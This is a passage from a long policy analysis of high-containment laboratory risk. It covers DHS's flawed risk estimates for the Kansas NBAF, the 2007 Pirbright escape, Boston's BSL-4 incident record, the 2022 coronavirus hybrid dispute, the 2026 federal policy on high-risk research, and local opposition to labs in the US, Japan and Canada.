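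The second committee approved of the method, which is standard in engineering and much better than the scenarios DHS had used in 2010. In an invented example, staff enter rooms with infected cattle 1,000 times a year. Their masks fail on 2.5 per cent of visits, their showers leave some virus behind 1 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent of contaminated workers go near livestock before the virus dies. The expected number of escapes is 1,000 × 0.025 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0025 a year, or one every 400 years. If masks really fail on 25 per cent of visits, that estimate is ten times too low, and the expected rate is one escape every 40 years.

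The mask figures in this example are real. The analysts started from a study in which about 25 percent of poorly fitted masks failed, and cut the rate to 2.5 percent because the laboratory would require masks to fit. The committee saw little support for a tenfold cut, especially for people doing heavy work with large animals. It also found that another study the analysts cited, of workers after Hurricane Katrina, reported a failure rate of around 75 percent.

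Other inputs were low too. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) found that DHS's rates of human error did not seem to be based on published research or experience. For at least one route, the analysts had assumed that staff in Kansas would make several times fewer mistakes than people with similar skills in similar laboratories. They also assumed that spilled laboratory cultures would contain 36,000 infectious units of virus per millilitre, and they chose their reference cells based on a 1966 paper. Scientists commonly grow the virus to between 100,000 and 10 million units per millilitre, and the committee judged DHS's figure at least 100 times too low for everyday work.

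Errors of this kind compound. If four factors in a multiplication are each five times too low, the result is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, or 625, times too low, even if none of the four looks outrageous by itself. DHS described its values as conservative, meaning that they would tend to overstate the danger, but the committee thought many of them tended to understate it.

The analysts also treated all failures as independent. In the invented example, a worker in a hurry may fit his mask badly and then skimp on the shower. If showers fail 10 per cent of the time for workers whose masks have failed, the expected interval between escapes drops from 400 years to 40, even though the overall rate of shower failure barely changes. A single power cut may likewise stop several machines at once. The National Research Council noted that power system failures were among the events missing from DHS's trees.

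The analysts also did not account properly for their own uncertainty. They ran the model with low, middle and high values for the amount of virus, then averaged the results, giving the middle value 90 per cent of the weight. The committee called this ad hoc and inconsistent with the mathematics of probability. A few very large releases may account for much of the danger, and this kind of average can hide them. Except in its epidemic modelling, DHS did little to show how the estimate would change if an assumption was wrong. Readers could not tell whether the plausible range around 0.11 per cent was 0.05 to 0.2 per cent or 0.01 to 20 per cent.

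### Earthquakes and tornadoes

Some of the errors made the laboratory look safer, but at least one made it look more dangerous. DHS concluded in 2012 that earthquakes and tornadoes were about 20 times more likely to cause a release than accidents in everyday work. Eastern Kansas has few earthquakes, and the committee found that DHS had overestimated this part of the risk.

To estimate the earthquake risk, DHS's analysts used figures for slow shaking, in which each cycle lasts a second. But buildings respond most to shaking at their own natural rhythm, which is slow for tall buildings and fast for low ones like the laboratory. The mistake made the relevant kind of earthquake look perhaps 20 times more likely than it was. The analysts also failed to allow for the strength of the structure, which may have inflated the chance of a release by several more powers of ten. For tornadoes, they assumed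 that no virus would escape in winds of up to 228 miles an hour and that all of it would escape somewhere above 260, without analyzing how the building would break.

The overestimate for natural disasters made it harder to see how low the estimate for ordinary accidents was. If disasters made up 20/21 of the total risk of 0.11 per cent, everyday work accounted for only about 0.005 per cent over 50 years. That is about one release in a million years, from a building where people would wash the pens of infected cattle every day. Correcting for four fivefold errors would multiply the risk from everyday work by 625, bringing it to about 3 per cent.

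The ranking of the dangers suggests where to spend money. On the 2012 ranking, DHS should have spent next on strengthening the building. But the 2010 analysts had named human error as the most likely cause of a release, and both committees took it more seriously than earthquakes, which points towards spending on training and supervision. The 2010 committee wanted senior staff to spend a year working in an existing high-containment laboratory before the new one opened.

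### Was either number right?

Neither committee made its own estimate, and the 2010 committee's instructions ruled one out. The second committee called the updated risk assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects" and said such low risks were inconsistent with what is known about most complex industrial systems, but it did not endorse the 70 percent estimate either.

Past releases provide a rough check. Pendell and colleagues cite 14 known or suspected releases of foot-and-mouth virus from laboratories around the world over about 50 years. If each laboratory had a 1 in 46,000 chance of a release each year, it would take nearly 13,000 laboratories to produce 14 releases in that time. Far fewer have worked on the virus. With 100 laboratories, which is only a guess, the average risk for each would have been about 0.3 per cent a year, or 13 per cent over 50 years. With 20, the 50-year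 risk would have been about 50 per cent.

A new American laboratory should be safer than this average, which includes old buildings with weaker containment. Some of the 14 releases are only suspected, although others may have gone unrecorded. Even so, the new laboratory would have to be more than 100 times safer than the average of 100 laboratories to justify DHS's figure. The true risk is probably far above 0.11 per cent and may be far below 70 per cent, and neither study narrows it much further.

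### What depends on the site

The 2010 committee accepted DHS's argument that the chance of a release would be much the same at any site. But the surroundings largely determine whether the virus then infects animals, how far it spreads and how much the outbreak costs, and the committee found that Manhattan's surroundings were unusually bad.

Cattle feedlots and breeding herds are within a few miles of the site, and Kansas State University's veterinary college, whose clinics treat large numbers of sick farm animals, is next door. An infected animal at the clinics could go home to its herd before anyone diagnosed it. Staff would also move between the university, its Biosecurity Research Institute and the federal laboratory, making it more likely that they would carry the virus out on boots and clothing. DHS's study had overlooked the clinics and these movements.

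DHS's model included sale barns, where farmers bring cattle to auction and one infected calf can start outbreaks on many unconnected farms. It showed that the barns near Manhattan made an outbreak much larger and more expensive. But the model covered the virus's spread in only seven states. It left out deer, wild pigs and sheep, as well as cattle that ranchers move between farms without an auction. It also assumed that officials could kill between 120 and 720 herds a day, which the committee did not believe.

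The 2012 update improved the model, but the second committee still thought it understated the size and length of an outbreak. DHS had assumed that better surveillance, vaccines and emergency plans would be in place by the time the laboratory opened, which it then expected in 2020. Many of these did not yet exist. The analysts also had not considered that the disease might become permanently established in the United States.

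The dispute over the two estimates was therefore mainly about a risk that DHS would have faced at any site. Settling it would have shown how much the choice of site mattered, but not whether Manhattan was a good choice. Suppose another site would have halved the expected damage from a release. At the 2010 costs, moving there would have saved between $3 billion and $17.5 billion if the risk of an outbreak was 70 percent, but only about $5 million to $28 million if it was 0.11 percent. Abandoning Kansas and starting again would have been worthwhile at the higher estimate, but at the lower one the delay alone would have cost more than the move saved.

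### The escape from Pirbright

In August 2007, British officials found foot-and-mouth disease on a cattle farm in Surrey, a few miles from Pirbright. A government-funded research institute and a vaccine company, Merial, shared a site there, and both worked with the virus. The strain on the farm dated from a 1967 outbreak and no longer circulated in the wild, so it had almost certainly come from the Pirbright site.

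The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, concluded that live virus had probably leaked from damaged drains leading to the site's final treatment plant. Heavy rain that summer could have helped bring it to the surface. Builders' vehicles probably carried contaminated mud off the site along a road that passed the first farm. Investigators could not establish for certain which of the two organisations released the virus.

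The Pirbright drains had been in poor condition for a long time, so the accident needed only rain and traffic, which are both common in England. Multiplying the chances of a leaking drain, a wet July and a muddy lorry passing a cattle farm would still have given a very small number. DHS's event trees also handled this sort of failure badly, because the analysts assumed that equipment either worked fully or did not work at all. The Pirbright drains kept carrying waste water while leaking some of it. The second committee listed leaks outside the containment area among the events that DHS had left out.

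The outbreak was small, reaching eight farms, all fairly near the site. It cost the government about £47 million and the livestock industry about £100 million. The total, roughly $300 million at the time, was about a thirtieth of DHS's lowest 2010 estimate for Kansas. The British epidemic of 2001, which did not start in a laboratory, lasted more than 220 days. Officials killed over six million animals, and losses came to $10–12 billion, according to figures that Pendell and colleagues cite.

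Speed explains much of the difference. In 2001, infected sheep had passed through markets and spread around the country before anyone noticed the disease. In 2007, the government stopped livestock movements across Britain as soon as it confirmed the first case. Even then, it declared the outbreak over too early, and new cases appeared within days. Pirbright therefore supports part of each side's argument about Kansas. A modern country can stop an escape cheaply if it detects the virus before infected animals reach a market, but there are livestock markets close to Manhattan.

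### What the studies left out about BSL-4

All of these figures concern foot-and-mouth disease. Neither study produced a comparable estimate for the BSL-4 rooms, and both excluded terrorism and other deliberate releases.

In 2010 DHS described the BSL-4 risks in words and argued that its calculations for foot-and-mouth and Rift Valley fever covered the range of danger. The committee disagreed, because both are BSL-3 viruses. In 2012 the analysts put rough numbers on 109 accident scenarios involving Nipah and Hendra viruses, but only for work with large animals, because DHS had misunderstood what the first committee wanted. The National Research Council pointed out that this treated all other BSL-4 work as if it carried no risk. The analysts also omitted earthquakes and tornadoes, which the same study ranked as the greatest threat to the foot-and-mouth rooms. Only one scenario included cutting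 up dead animals with saws and knives, which is among the most dangerous jobs in such a laboratory.

The data were barely good enough to support numerical estimates. To estimate how much virus would infect a person or a cow, the analysts scaled up results from injected hamsters by body weight, although a virus, unlike a chemical, multiplies inside its host. They also assumed that a Nipah outbreak would affect 71,400 animals, the average of 14 outbreaks. Officials killed more than a million pigs in one of those outbreaks, in Malaysia, and none in the other 13, so the average doesn't resemble any of them. The committee was more worried that Nipah might reach wild pigs or American bats, where it might be impossible to eradicate.

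The choice of Manhattan also had a drawback for handling human disease. Its hospital had isolation rooms, but the area had only one infectious disease physician, whereas the BSL-4 laboratories in Atlanta and Galveston have large medical centres nearby. Doctors in Manhattan might miss an infection, as doctors in Boston did with tularemia. In 2000, doctors took nearly two months to diagnose glanders, a bacterial disease of horses, in a scientist who studied it at an army laboratory in Maryland. Nipah sometimes passes between people, so with a delay that long in Kansas, an infected worker could infect others before doctors connected the illness to the laboratory.

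## What has happened since the two laboratories were built?

The Kansas laboratory has not yet handled foot-and-mouth virus, Nipah or any other pathogen that its opponents worried about. The Boston laboratory has studied Ebola and Marburg viruses at BSL-4. Its biggest public controversy since then, however, concerned a BSL-3 experiment on the virus that causes COVID-19, which was unknown when NIH finished its risk assessment in 2012.

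### A faulty handover in Kansas

Officials have repeatedly been wrong about when the Kansas laboratory would open. In 2019 Congress provided money on the understanding that it would be fully operational by the end of 2022, according to USDA's *NBAF Document Library*. A year later USDA told Congress to expect fiscal year 2025. Salina Post's *Moran responds to negative National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility report* (2026) recounts that Tom Vilsack, then secretary of agriculture, testified in April 2024 that the laboratory should be "significantly operational" by the end of that year. When the USDA Office of Inspector General reported in July 2026, staff were still working only at BSL-1 and BSL-2.

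The trouble lay in commissioning, when engineers test a finished building's systems and document that they work as designed. The select agent programme will not register a laboratory without that documentation. DHS delivered a commissioning report in July 2023 and considered its job done. USDA already had doubts and had hired an outside firm in May to check the work. The firm found no major exceptions in the building's design and construction, but it found that DHS had skipped some required commissioning tasks. It listed 5 items as failures and another 174 as either inconclusive (117) or missing (57), which meant the paperwork could not show whether anything was wrong with them.

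USDA accepted the building anyway in February 2024. Its officials knew that the laboratory needed repairs, though not how many, and thought that taking ownership was the most efficient way to get them done. The 2019 agreement between USDA and DHS made DHS responsible for commissioning but did not require the laboratory to meet the select agent programme's requirements, and the two departments let it expire in 2022. DHS could therefore say that it had met its obligations even though it had handed over rooms that USDA could not use.

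A new contractor then inspected the building. By September 2025 it had listed 115 problems, most of which occurred in several places and some in hundreds. Sixteen were serious enough that the laboratory might fail its select agent inspection. They included interruptions to the air supply, badly sealed rooms, and faults in air pressure and its monitoring. A BSL-3 room relies on its air supply, seals and air pressure to keep pathogens inside. USDA had separately found 34 problems with handling animals safely. By then it had fixed 21, but it was still designing some drains and the seals around electrical parts, and had not yet installed gates to stop animals from wandering.

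The inspector general put the monetary impact at $78.4 million as of April 2026. About $40.5 million went to repairs and a second round of commissioning, and another $2.6 million had yet to be committed. The remaining $35.3 million was the cost of operating laboratory units that could not do their intended research. USDA would have spent much of that $35.3 million anyway, so it is better understood as lost research than as added spending. The total excludes whatever the BSL-4 rooms will need.

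USDA planned to submit its BSL-3 documents in November 2026 and hoped for registration in spring 2027. It had no date for bringing in the first animals or opening the BSL-4 rooms, but it promised a BSL-4 timetable by the end of September. Jerry Moran, a Kansas senator who helps oversee the laboratory's funding, said in August that "further delays cannot be tolerated". By early December, USDA had apparently announced neither the submission nor the timetable.

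USDA stopped doing research on Plum Island in 2025, although diagnostic work continues there. Federal research on live foot-and-mouth virus took place only on the island, so it has presumably stopped for now, leaving a gap between the old laboratory and the new one. USDA is relying on a backup site if it needs one.

### What would a clean record prove?

The Kansas laboratory has operated since 2023 without a release, but it has never held the foot-and-mouth virus, so this record is not evidence that it can contain that virus.

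Even after the virus arrives, it will take many years without an outbreak to learn much about the risk. The 2010 assessment implied a 2.4 per cent chance of an outbreak each year. If that was right, the chance of getting through ten years without one would be 0.976¹⁰, or about 78 per cent. If the 2012 estimate of one release in 46,000 years was right, ten years without an outbreak would be almost certain. Such a record would therefore be weak evidence for either estimate over the other. Under the higher estimate, the chance of having had no outbreak would fall below 50 per cent only after about 29 years, in the mid-2050s if work starts in 2027.

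An early accident would be far more informative. The higher estimate gives a 22 per cent chance of an outbreak in the first decade and the lower one about 0.02 per cent, so an outbreak in that decade would be very strong evidence against the lower estimate.

The inspector general's findings also point to two risks that the old estimates left out. Both assessments described a building that worked as designed until some component failed, so they did not cover a room that had leaked slightly since it was built. The analysts did not ask how likely one department was to hand another a laboratory with untested containment, which, given what happened, was not a remote possibility.

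The system caught this failure while the rooms were still empty, so a leaky seal put no animal at risk. USDA had doubts, hired someone to check, and could not legally bring in select agents until inspectors were satisfied. But the reviews that Congress demanded before construction could not have found these faults because they covered only the plans, and the community had agreed to host the laboratory based on those plans.

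### Boston's operating record

The federal government is still paying for the Boston laboratory. In November 2026 NIAID awarded it $57.5 million over five years for security, maintenance, training and compliance with regulations, according to The Brink's *NIH Awards $57.5 Million to Boston University’s National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories* (2026). NIH also gave $7.5 million in 2024 to modernise the building.

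The laboratory's current work is also the best argument for having it. An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had by then infected more than 10,000 people and killed nearly 5,000. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola strain, and there was no approved vaccine or treatment for it. Boston's scientists have joined an international effort to develop and test a vaccine, working with a large manufacturer. If they succeed, most of the benefit will go to people far from Boston. Arguments about construction jobs can easily overlook that a laboratory's benefits, like its dangers, can reach that far.

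Boston University publishes short summaries of its accidents every quarter. Its *BU Incident Report Summary Q2 2023* (2023) describes two events. A specialist in the BSL-4 rooms cut a finger on the sharp corner of a metal plate, and someone tore an outer glove while dissecting a primate, though the inner glove held. The university's *Potential Exposure Incident Summary Report Q2 2025* (2025) describes a near miss and another torn glove in the BSL-4 rooms within two weeks. The university judged that neither had exposed anyone. None of the four entries mentions an infection. The university replaced the plate, changed the dissection procedure and retrained staff.

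The university told the Boston Public Health Commission about the cut finger and both 2025 events, but not about the 2023 glove incident. The circumstances may have differed, or the university may have become more careful about reporting. Either way, a rise in reported incidents would not necessarily mean a rise in accidents.

Accidents also happen at lower containment levels. Boston University's *BU Agent Incident Reporting Summary July to September 2025* (2025) reports that a mouse inoculated with West Nile virus bit a PhD student in a BSL-2 laboratory in the summer of 2025.

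These records fit NIH's forecast of one or more needlesticks or near misses a year. They cannot be used to test its estimate for accidents that nobody notices or reports, which mattered most for the public, because the log would not include them. Less than a decade of BSL-4 work also provides almost no evidence about infections that NIH expected only once in several centuries or more.

Still, the log is an improvement on 2004, when the university was slow to report its tularemia cases. The city also requires the university's biosafety committee to hold a public meeting every year, according to Boston University's *September 2024 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025).

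### The 2022 coronavirus dispute

In October 2022 the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, reported that scientists at the Boston laboratory had created "a new deadly COVID strain". They had combined parts of two existing strains, omicron and the original one from Wuhan. Boston University's *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* called the coverage false and said that the research had made the virus less dangerous. That claim makes sense only if the hybrid is compared with the original strain, while critics stressed that it was deadlier to laboratory mice than omicron.

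Two local bodies, the Boston Public Health Commission and the university's institutional biosafety committee, had approved the work. The committee is a panel of scientists and community members that reviews experiments. It approved the work after an extra review by a subcommittee on dual-use research (research that somebody could misuse), according to Boston University's *November 2022 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2023).

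NIAID had not approved the hybrid and did not know about it, Offord reported in *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*. The federal rules of the time required a special review of any proposal for federal money if scientists could reasonably anticipate that the work would make a dangerous virus more transmissible or more deadly, Popular Science explained. The director of the Boston team said that he had no duty to tell NIAID because its money had not supported that part of the work. He also admitted that the guidelines were not completely clear, and called it "a murky world". Critics questioned NIAID's funding, as well as the ethics and scientific value of making such viruses at all.

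NIH opened an inquiry (Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH to probe Boston University's research involving lab-made COVID-19 strain*). Boston University said in *BU Responds to NIH Funding Clarification Request after False Stories* that NIH's questions about compliance concerned how the scientists had cited their grants, not safety. The university promised its researchers clearer advice on acknowledging funders. The dispute faded, and NIH seems never to have published a ruling on the question that started it, which was whether the experiment had needed federal review.

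If the team's director was right, whether researchers had to tell the federal agency about an experiment in the laboratory depended on which grant paid for the work. That is odd, because the same agency had paid for most of the building, and federal officials had spent years studying whether it should stand in the South End.

The siting reviews could not have filled the gap. A site approval covers a building and, at most, the pathogens that scientists may keep there. NIH's 2012 assessment estimated how thirteen known pathogens would spread, but an experiment can change how a pathogen spreads. If every infected person is equally infectious, raising a virus's reproduction number from 0.9 to 1.2 would raise the chance that a single unnoticed infection starts a lasting outbreak from zero to 31 per cent, even with the same building and neighbours. Most experiments do not make a virus spread more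 easily, and some weaken it, but reviewers who approve a site before anyone has proposed the experiments cannot tell which ones will.

Boston partly deals with this because the city's commission and the university's committee review projects as well as laboratory rooms. In November 2022, the committee's chair had the lead scientist add more about the hybrid viruses and the tests on them to the protocol, which suggests that the version on file had little detail.

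### Federal rules on risky experiments

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The government paused funding for some of it in 2014 and set up a special review in 2017. Reason (2025) reported that the review panel considered only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. In 2024 the government introduced a broader policy but quickly rescinded it, as Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) recount in a study of biosafety staff.

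An executive order in May 2025 suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials had written new rules. It also directed the White House science office to develop a strategy for research without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The new rules appeared more than fourteen months later, on July 20, 2026, as the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

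The policy bans federal funding for an experiment that meets two conditions. The experiment must aim at, or carry a substantial risk of, one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or helping it evade immunity. It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The policy's examples include a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals and a loss of trade in an important farm product, so an escape of a modified livestock virus could qualify. The officials who chose Boston and Manhattan as sites never had to apply a test in which the size of the harm to the whole country can be decisive.

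Experiments that only might meet the definition can go ahead after a review. The lead scientist decides whether a proposed experiment might meet it and attests to that decision in writing. If it might, the scientist and a review panel at the institution weigh the risks and benefits. If a federal agency then wants to fund the work, the scientist and the panel write a fuller assessment and a plan for avoiding any banned result. A single federal review body studies both documents, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency, which decides. In an emergency, or for reasons of national security, the review can take 30 days or less.

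The policy's weak point is its first step, because the scientist who wants to do the experiment is the first to judge whether it needs review. To compensate, the federal body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists said did not need review, and an institution that violates the policy can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Whether that is enough will depend on how many borderline cases scientists recognise as borderline.

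The policy only partly settles the argument of 2022. An institution that takes federal money must now evaluate all its life sciences research against the definitions, regardless of who funds it. It must report risky work with other funding to a federal agency once a year, but does not need that agency's permission. A team in Boston's position would therefore have to disclose the experiment, but perhaps only after doing it. Institutions with no federal funding are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. The policy also exempts most purely computational work, although the White House science office will convene a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

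Scientists disagreed about the policy as soon as it came out. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy defined the restricted categories so broadly that it would hinder the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, wanted the government to spend on safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) noted that even some people who favour tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion. The vagueness is hard to avoid because the clearer alternative, the lists of pathogens that earlier policies partly relied on, misses anything new. This policy covers new cases by relying on judgments about consequences, but scientists can't be sure what those judgments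 will be.

For now, the pause matters more than the definitions. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that work it had already flagged would stay suspended until it issued its own requirements. Its guidance was due in mid-November, but NIH had apparently not published it by early December, so the suspension presumably continues.

### What local people can influence

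Local people have their most regular role on institutional biosafety committees, which NIH requires at institutions that take its money and do genetic engineering. At least two members must represent the health and environmental interests of the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution, according to NIH's *Tool for the Self-Assessment of the Institutional Biosafety Committee* (2009). Since June 2025 the committees have had to post their minutes online, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The Kansas laboratory's committee posted minutes of eight meetings in the first year.

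Other bodies give local people less. The table shows who now has a say over an experiment that might make a pathogen more dangerous.

| Body | What it does | Role for local people |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional biosafety committee | Reviews experiments and their containment | At least two community members; public minutes |
| Boston Public Health Commission (Boston only) | Issues city permits and approves some research | A city agency; requires a yearly public meeting of the university's committee |
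| Institution's review panel under the 2026 policy | Weighs risks and benefits with the lead scientist | Institutions are "encouraged" to include local members |
| Federal review body | Recommends whether an agency should fund the work | No reserved seat; publishes a yearly report |
| Federal funding agency | Decides on the money | None specified |

The review panels will handle the experiments that neighbours care about most. The policy requires panels to have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, and lets institutions use non-disclosure agreements to protect sensitive information. A neighbour who gets a seat might then be unable to tell other residents what the panel discussed. There are good reasons to keep secret how to make a virus more dangerous, but secrecy limits what a community representative can do.

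NIH proposed changes to the biosafety committees in August 2026. Its current guidelines cover genetic engineering, and the draft, published with its *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend them to unmodified pathogens that cause human disease, and to toxins and prions. An institution with any NIH funding would have to apply the rules to all its research of this kind, including work that others pay for. NIH's comparison of the old and new rules (2026) describes two changes that matter to neighbours and would affect them in opposite ways.

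The draft would require institutions to post every incident report on a public website, including minor ones that NIH does not need to see. People can now use the Freedom of Information Act to request the reports that institutions send to NIH, but this helps only those who already suspect something. Boston University already publishes summaries, but many other institutions would have to start.

The draft would also let one committee member, or a small group, approve certain lower-risk experiments for the whole committee, which the current rules forbid. This would save time on routine work, most of which deserves less attention than it gets. But the category includes work with unmodified pathogens of moderate risk, which laboratories usually handle at BSL-2, and the community members might not see those proposals before approval. The scientists in the tularemia case believed they were doing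 this sort of work.

The draft may reduce oversight in Kansas because it covers only research with a known or potential risk to human health. Genetic engineering of foot-and-mouth virus, which mainly threatens livestock, needs a biosafety committee's attention under the current guidelines but seems to fall outside the draft, although the select agent rules would still apply. NIH accepted comments on the draft until October 19, 2026, and the final policy is to take effect six months after publication.

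## What happened when other communities opposed such laboratories?

Boston's opponents won years of delay and a better risk study, but the laboratory opened on the site the university had chosen. Elsewhere, one university lost its bid amid local opposition, and opponents kept a finished laboratory from its intended work for decades. Others won smaller concessions, such as rooftop loudspeakers, or nothing.

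The six cases in the table are not a random sample, because sites that developers quietly drop and laboratories that open without complaint leave few records. Loud disputes also seem to be uncommon. In *Community at Risk*, Beamish counted local newspaper articles from the seven places that bid for the national laboratories NIAID funded in 2003, covering the year before the award. The Davis Enterprise in California ran 237, Galveston's paper 25, the Boston Globe 21, and the papers in Albany, Baltimore and Chicago five or fewer each.

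| Place | Who objected | Their power | What they obtained | Did the work go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, California | City council, residents, some professors | Almost none over approval; some influence on the funder | The university lost its bid in 2003 | Yes, to Boston and Galveston |
| Musashimurayama, Tokyo | Residents | Political: ministers waited for the city's agreement | No BSL-4 work for over 30 years; a promise to report accidents | Partly, to other countries |
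| Nagasaki, Japan | Some neighbours | Seats on an advisory committee | Safety rules, information, loudspeakers | No |
| Hamilton, Montana | Local and environmental groups | Federal environmental law | A fuller environmental study | No |
| Saskatoon, Canada | Little visible opposition | Consultation and a liaison committee | Information | No |
| Fort Collins, Colorado | National campaigners, members of Congress | Pressure on federal funding | Nothing clear so far | Partly, by design |

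### A lost bid in Davis

In February 2003 the University of California, Davis, asked NIH for money to build a $200 million BSL-4 laboratory on its campus, in the competition that Boston University later won. The city council voted unanimously against the plan. It told NIH that the laboratory would "remain an unwelcome project" however many information meetings the university held, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biolab Proposal Splits City, Campus* (2003). Some professors also opposed the plan. Miriam Wells, an anthropologist who coordinated them, said they did not object to vaccine research but did not want this kind of work on an undergraduate campus.

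The council had little say in approving the laboratory, as News & Review's *Is it safe?* pointed out. It was also at odds with the boards of Yolo County, which includes Davis, and Sacramento County. Both endorsed the bid, as did the public health directors of California's 58 counties, according to UC Davis' *Council considers letter opposing lab*. The council could still influence the funding, because university officials described local support as critical to winning it.

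The university made its position worse by waiting three months after preparing the proposal before making the details public. An administrator explained that staff had spent much of that time asking public officials what questions to expect from residents. Then in February a monkey escaped from the university's primate centre, which added to the fears, according to the Ecology Center's *When It's Ebola, NIMBY Makes Sense*.

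In March the university asked NIH whether it would consider another site. The small city of Winters and rural Yuba County said they might take the laboratory, but NIH ruled out any off-campus site because it would change the scope of the application (UC Davis' *NIH will not support lab off campus*). That September NIH chose Boston and Galveston.

Nobody has shown that Davis lost the grant because of the opposition. Five of the seven bidders lost, and most of them had faced far less public argument. But in *West coast BSL competition heats up*, Brickley called Davis a strong contender and reported that NIH wanted at least one of the laboratories on the West Coast. NIH ultimately chose no site there. The opposition may well have mattered, but a West Coast location was evidently not decisive, since NIH also rejected a bid from Oregon.

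### Two laboratories in Japan

Japan's National Institute of Infectious Diseases finished a BSL-4 laboratory in Musashimurayama, in the western suburbs of Tokyo, in 1981. Residents objected, and the institute did not use it at that level. By 2015 Japan was the only G7 country whose BSL-4 laboratory was not operating as one, according to *国立感染研村山庁舎施設のBSL-4施設としての指定について*, a Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare briefing on the laboratory's status. The health minister has the power to designate BSL-4 laboratories, so the residents' influence over this one was political.

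The Ebola epidemic in West Africa made Japan's government less willing to wait. In November 2014 the health minister met the mayor, and the ministry then held five meetings of a council that included neighbourhood representatives. The mayor and the ministry reached an agreement on August 3, 2015. Shen (2015), in *Ebola Spurs Creation of Japan's First Maximum-Security Biolab*, wrote that more than three decades of political opposition had been swept away.

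Some residents still objected in 2019, when the government wanted to import Ebola and four other viruses, partly to prepare for visitors to the Tokyo Olympics. The NZ Herald reported that one resident called it "nonsense" to expect people to accept the plan because of the Olympics. The mayor approved it despite the objections, according to Ryall, and the viruses arrived that September. The ministry promised to tell the city about any accidents and to consider eventually moving the laboratory (AsiaNews' *Japan to import lethal viruses to prepare for the Olympics*).

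In Nagasaki, the local governments sided with the university before construction of its BSL-4 laboratory began. In November 2016 the national government offered to provide safety measures if they backed the laboratory, according to The Japan Times (2016). Five days later the city and the prefecture agreed to work with the university, despite residents' safety concerns. A 2018 petition to the city council asked that construction not start unless at least 60 per cent of neighbours and citizens agreed (Nagasaki City's *平成30年6月市議会教育厚生委員会資料* (2018)). The petitioners do not seem to have won this condition, and builders completed the laboratory in 2021.

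What neighbours did get was a committee, which met 54 times between 2016 and February 2026. Nagasaki University's *地域住民の意見を踏まえて長崎大学がBSL-4施設に講じた安全対策措置について* (2026) describes five measures that residents on the committee had called the most important:

- The university wrote safety rules after reviewing 169 possible risks with the committee. The rules limit who may enter, require regular drills and protect the independence of the safety staff.
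- It will publish what its scientists do in the BSL-4 rooms, including the names of the viruses, unless security or intellectual property prevents it.
- It put loudspeakers on the roof to warn the neighbourhood of an accident. In a test in October 2025, staff had to raise the volume twice before listeners could hear the message at all three checkpoints.
- Its president pledged that nobody would use the laboratory for military research.
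- The city added a separate section on the laboratory to its disaster plan.

This is the university's own account, and it does not show which measures the university would have taken anyway. Japanese law already required the university to have safety rules, though the university says the residents' suggestions went beyond the legal minimum. The rules became binding in January 2025, when the health minister designated the laboratory, so a later president cannot simply ignore them.

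The committee can advise but has no veto. In February 2025 only seven of its 20 members came from the neighbourhood, and its chair headed the university's own research centre, according to MEXT (2025), Japan's education ministry. In the winter of 2020–21 the university was sending reports to 3,500 nearby households, but one committee member complained that his had never arrived (Nagasaki City, *所管事項調査に関する資料*, 2021). In November 2025 another member told the university that nothing they discussed would work without trust between it and the residents, according to minutes published by Nagasaki University (2026). At the time, staff were still training with viruses that pose little danger to people. The university needs further government approval before it can bring in BSL-4 pathogens.

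### Hamilton, Saskatoon and Fort Collins

Rocky Mountain Laboratories, part of NIAID, has worked in Hamilton, Montana, since the early twentieth century. When it planned a BSL-4 building there in 2002, a local group, the Coalition for a Safe Lab, pressed for a fuller environmental review. Officials then agreed to do a full environmental impact study instead of a shorter analysis. Mary Wulff of the coalition called this a small victory, but told Grandstaff, a journalist in Hamilton, that her personal goal was "to see this not happen".

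Opponents also sued to block construction. They feared that the laboratory would attract terrorists or that pathogens would escape into the community, according to the Environmental News Network. Construction nevertheless began in September 2004, and the building opened in March 2008 (Federation of American Scientists (2009)). NIH's *Waste Management Plan* for the site lists "legal settlement agreements" among the requirements it has to meet, which suggests that a settlement set lasting conditions on how the laboratory handles or burns its waste.

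The county later had a seat on the biosafety committee that approves the laboratory's experiments. Rocky Mountain Laboratories (2013) confirmed the appointment of a county commissioner in a letter. The seat gives an elected official a regular part in decisions about the research, but not a veto. It does not protect the public from staff who break the rules. In June 2026, federal prosecutors charged two of the laboratory's researchers with smuggling monkeypox virus samples into the United States and lying to investigators, the Mountain Journal reported.

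In Saskatoon, the University of Saskatchewan is upgrading a laboratory to containment level 4, Canada's equivalent of BSL-4. It set up a community liaison committee in May 2007, before it had built the level 3 laboratory (University of Saskatchewan's *Community Liaison Committee Launched for U of S InterVac* (2007)). When the university proposed the upgrade in January 2022, it presented the plan to a city committee and held three days of online consultation, according to Global News. Certification is expected in 2027. In *Containment Level 4 in Saskatoon* (2026), VIDO, the institute that runs the laboratory, invites residents to bring questions to the liaison committee. The document mentions no opposition, though the operator has little reason to draw attention to any.

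Canada's government-run National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg has a similar committee. The committee's official purpose, according to its *Community Liaison Committee Terms of Reference* (2025), is to maintain "public trust, confidence, and cooperation". A committee with this purpose can pass on complaints and warnings, but residents who want to stop a laboratory need another way to do it.

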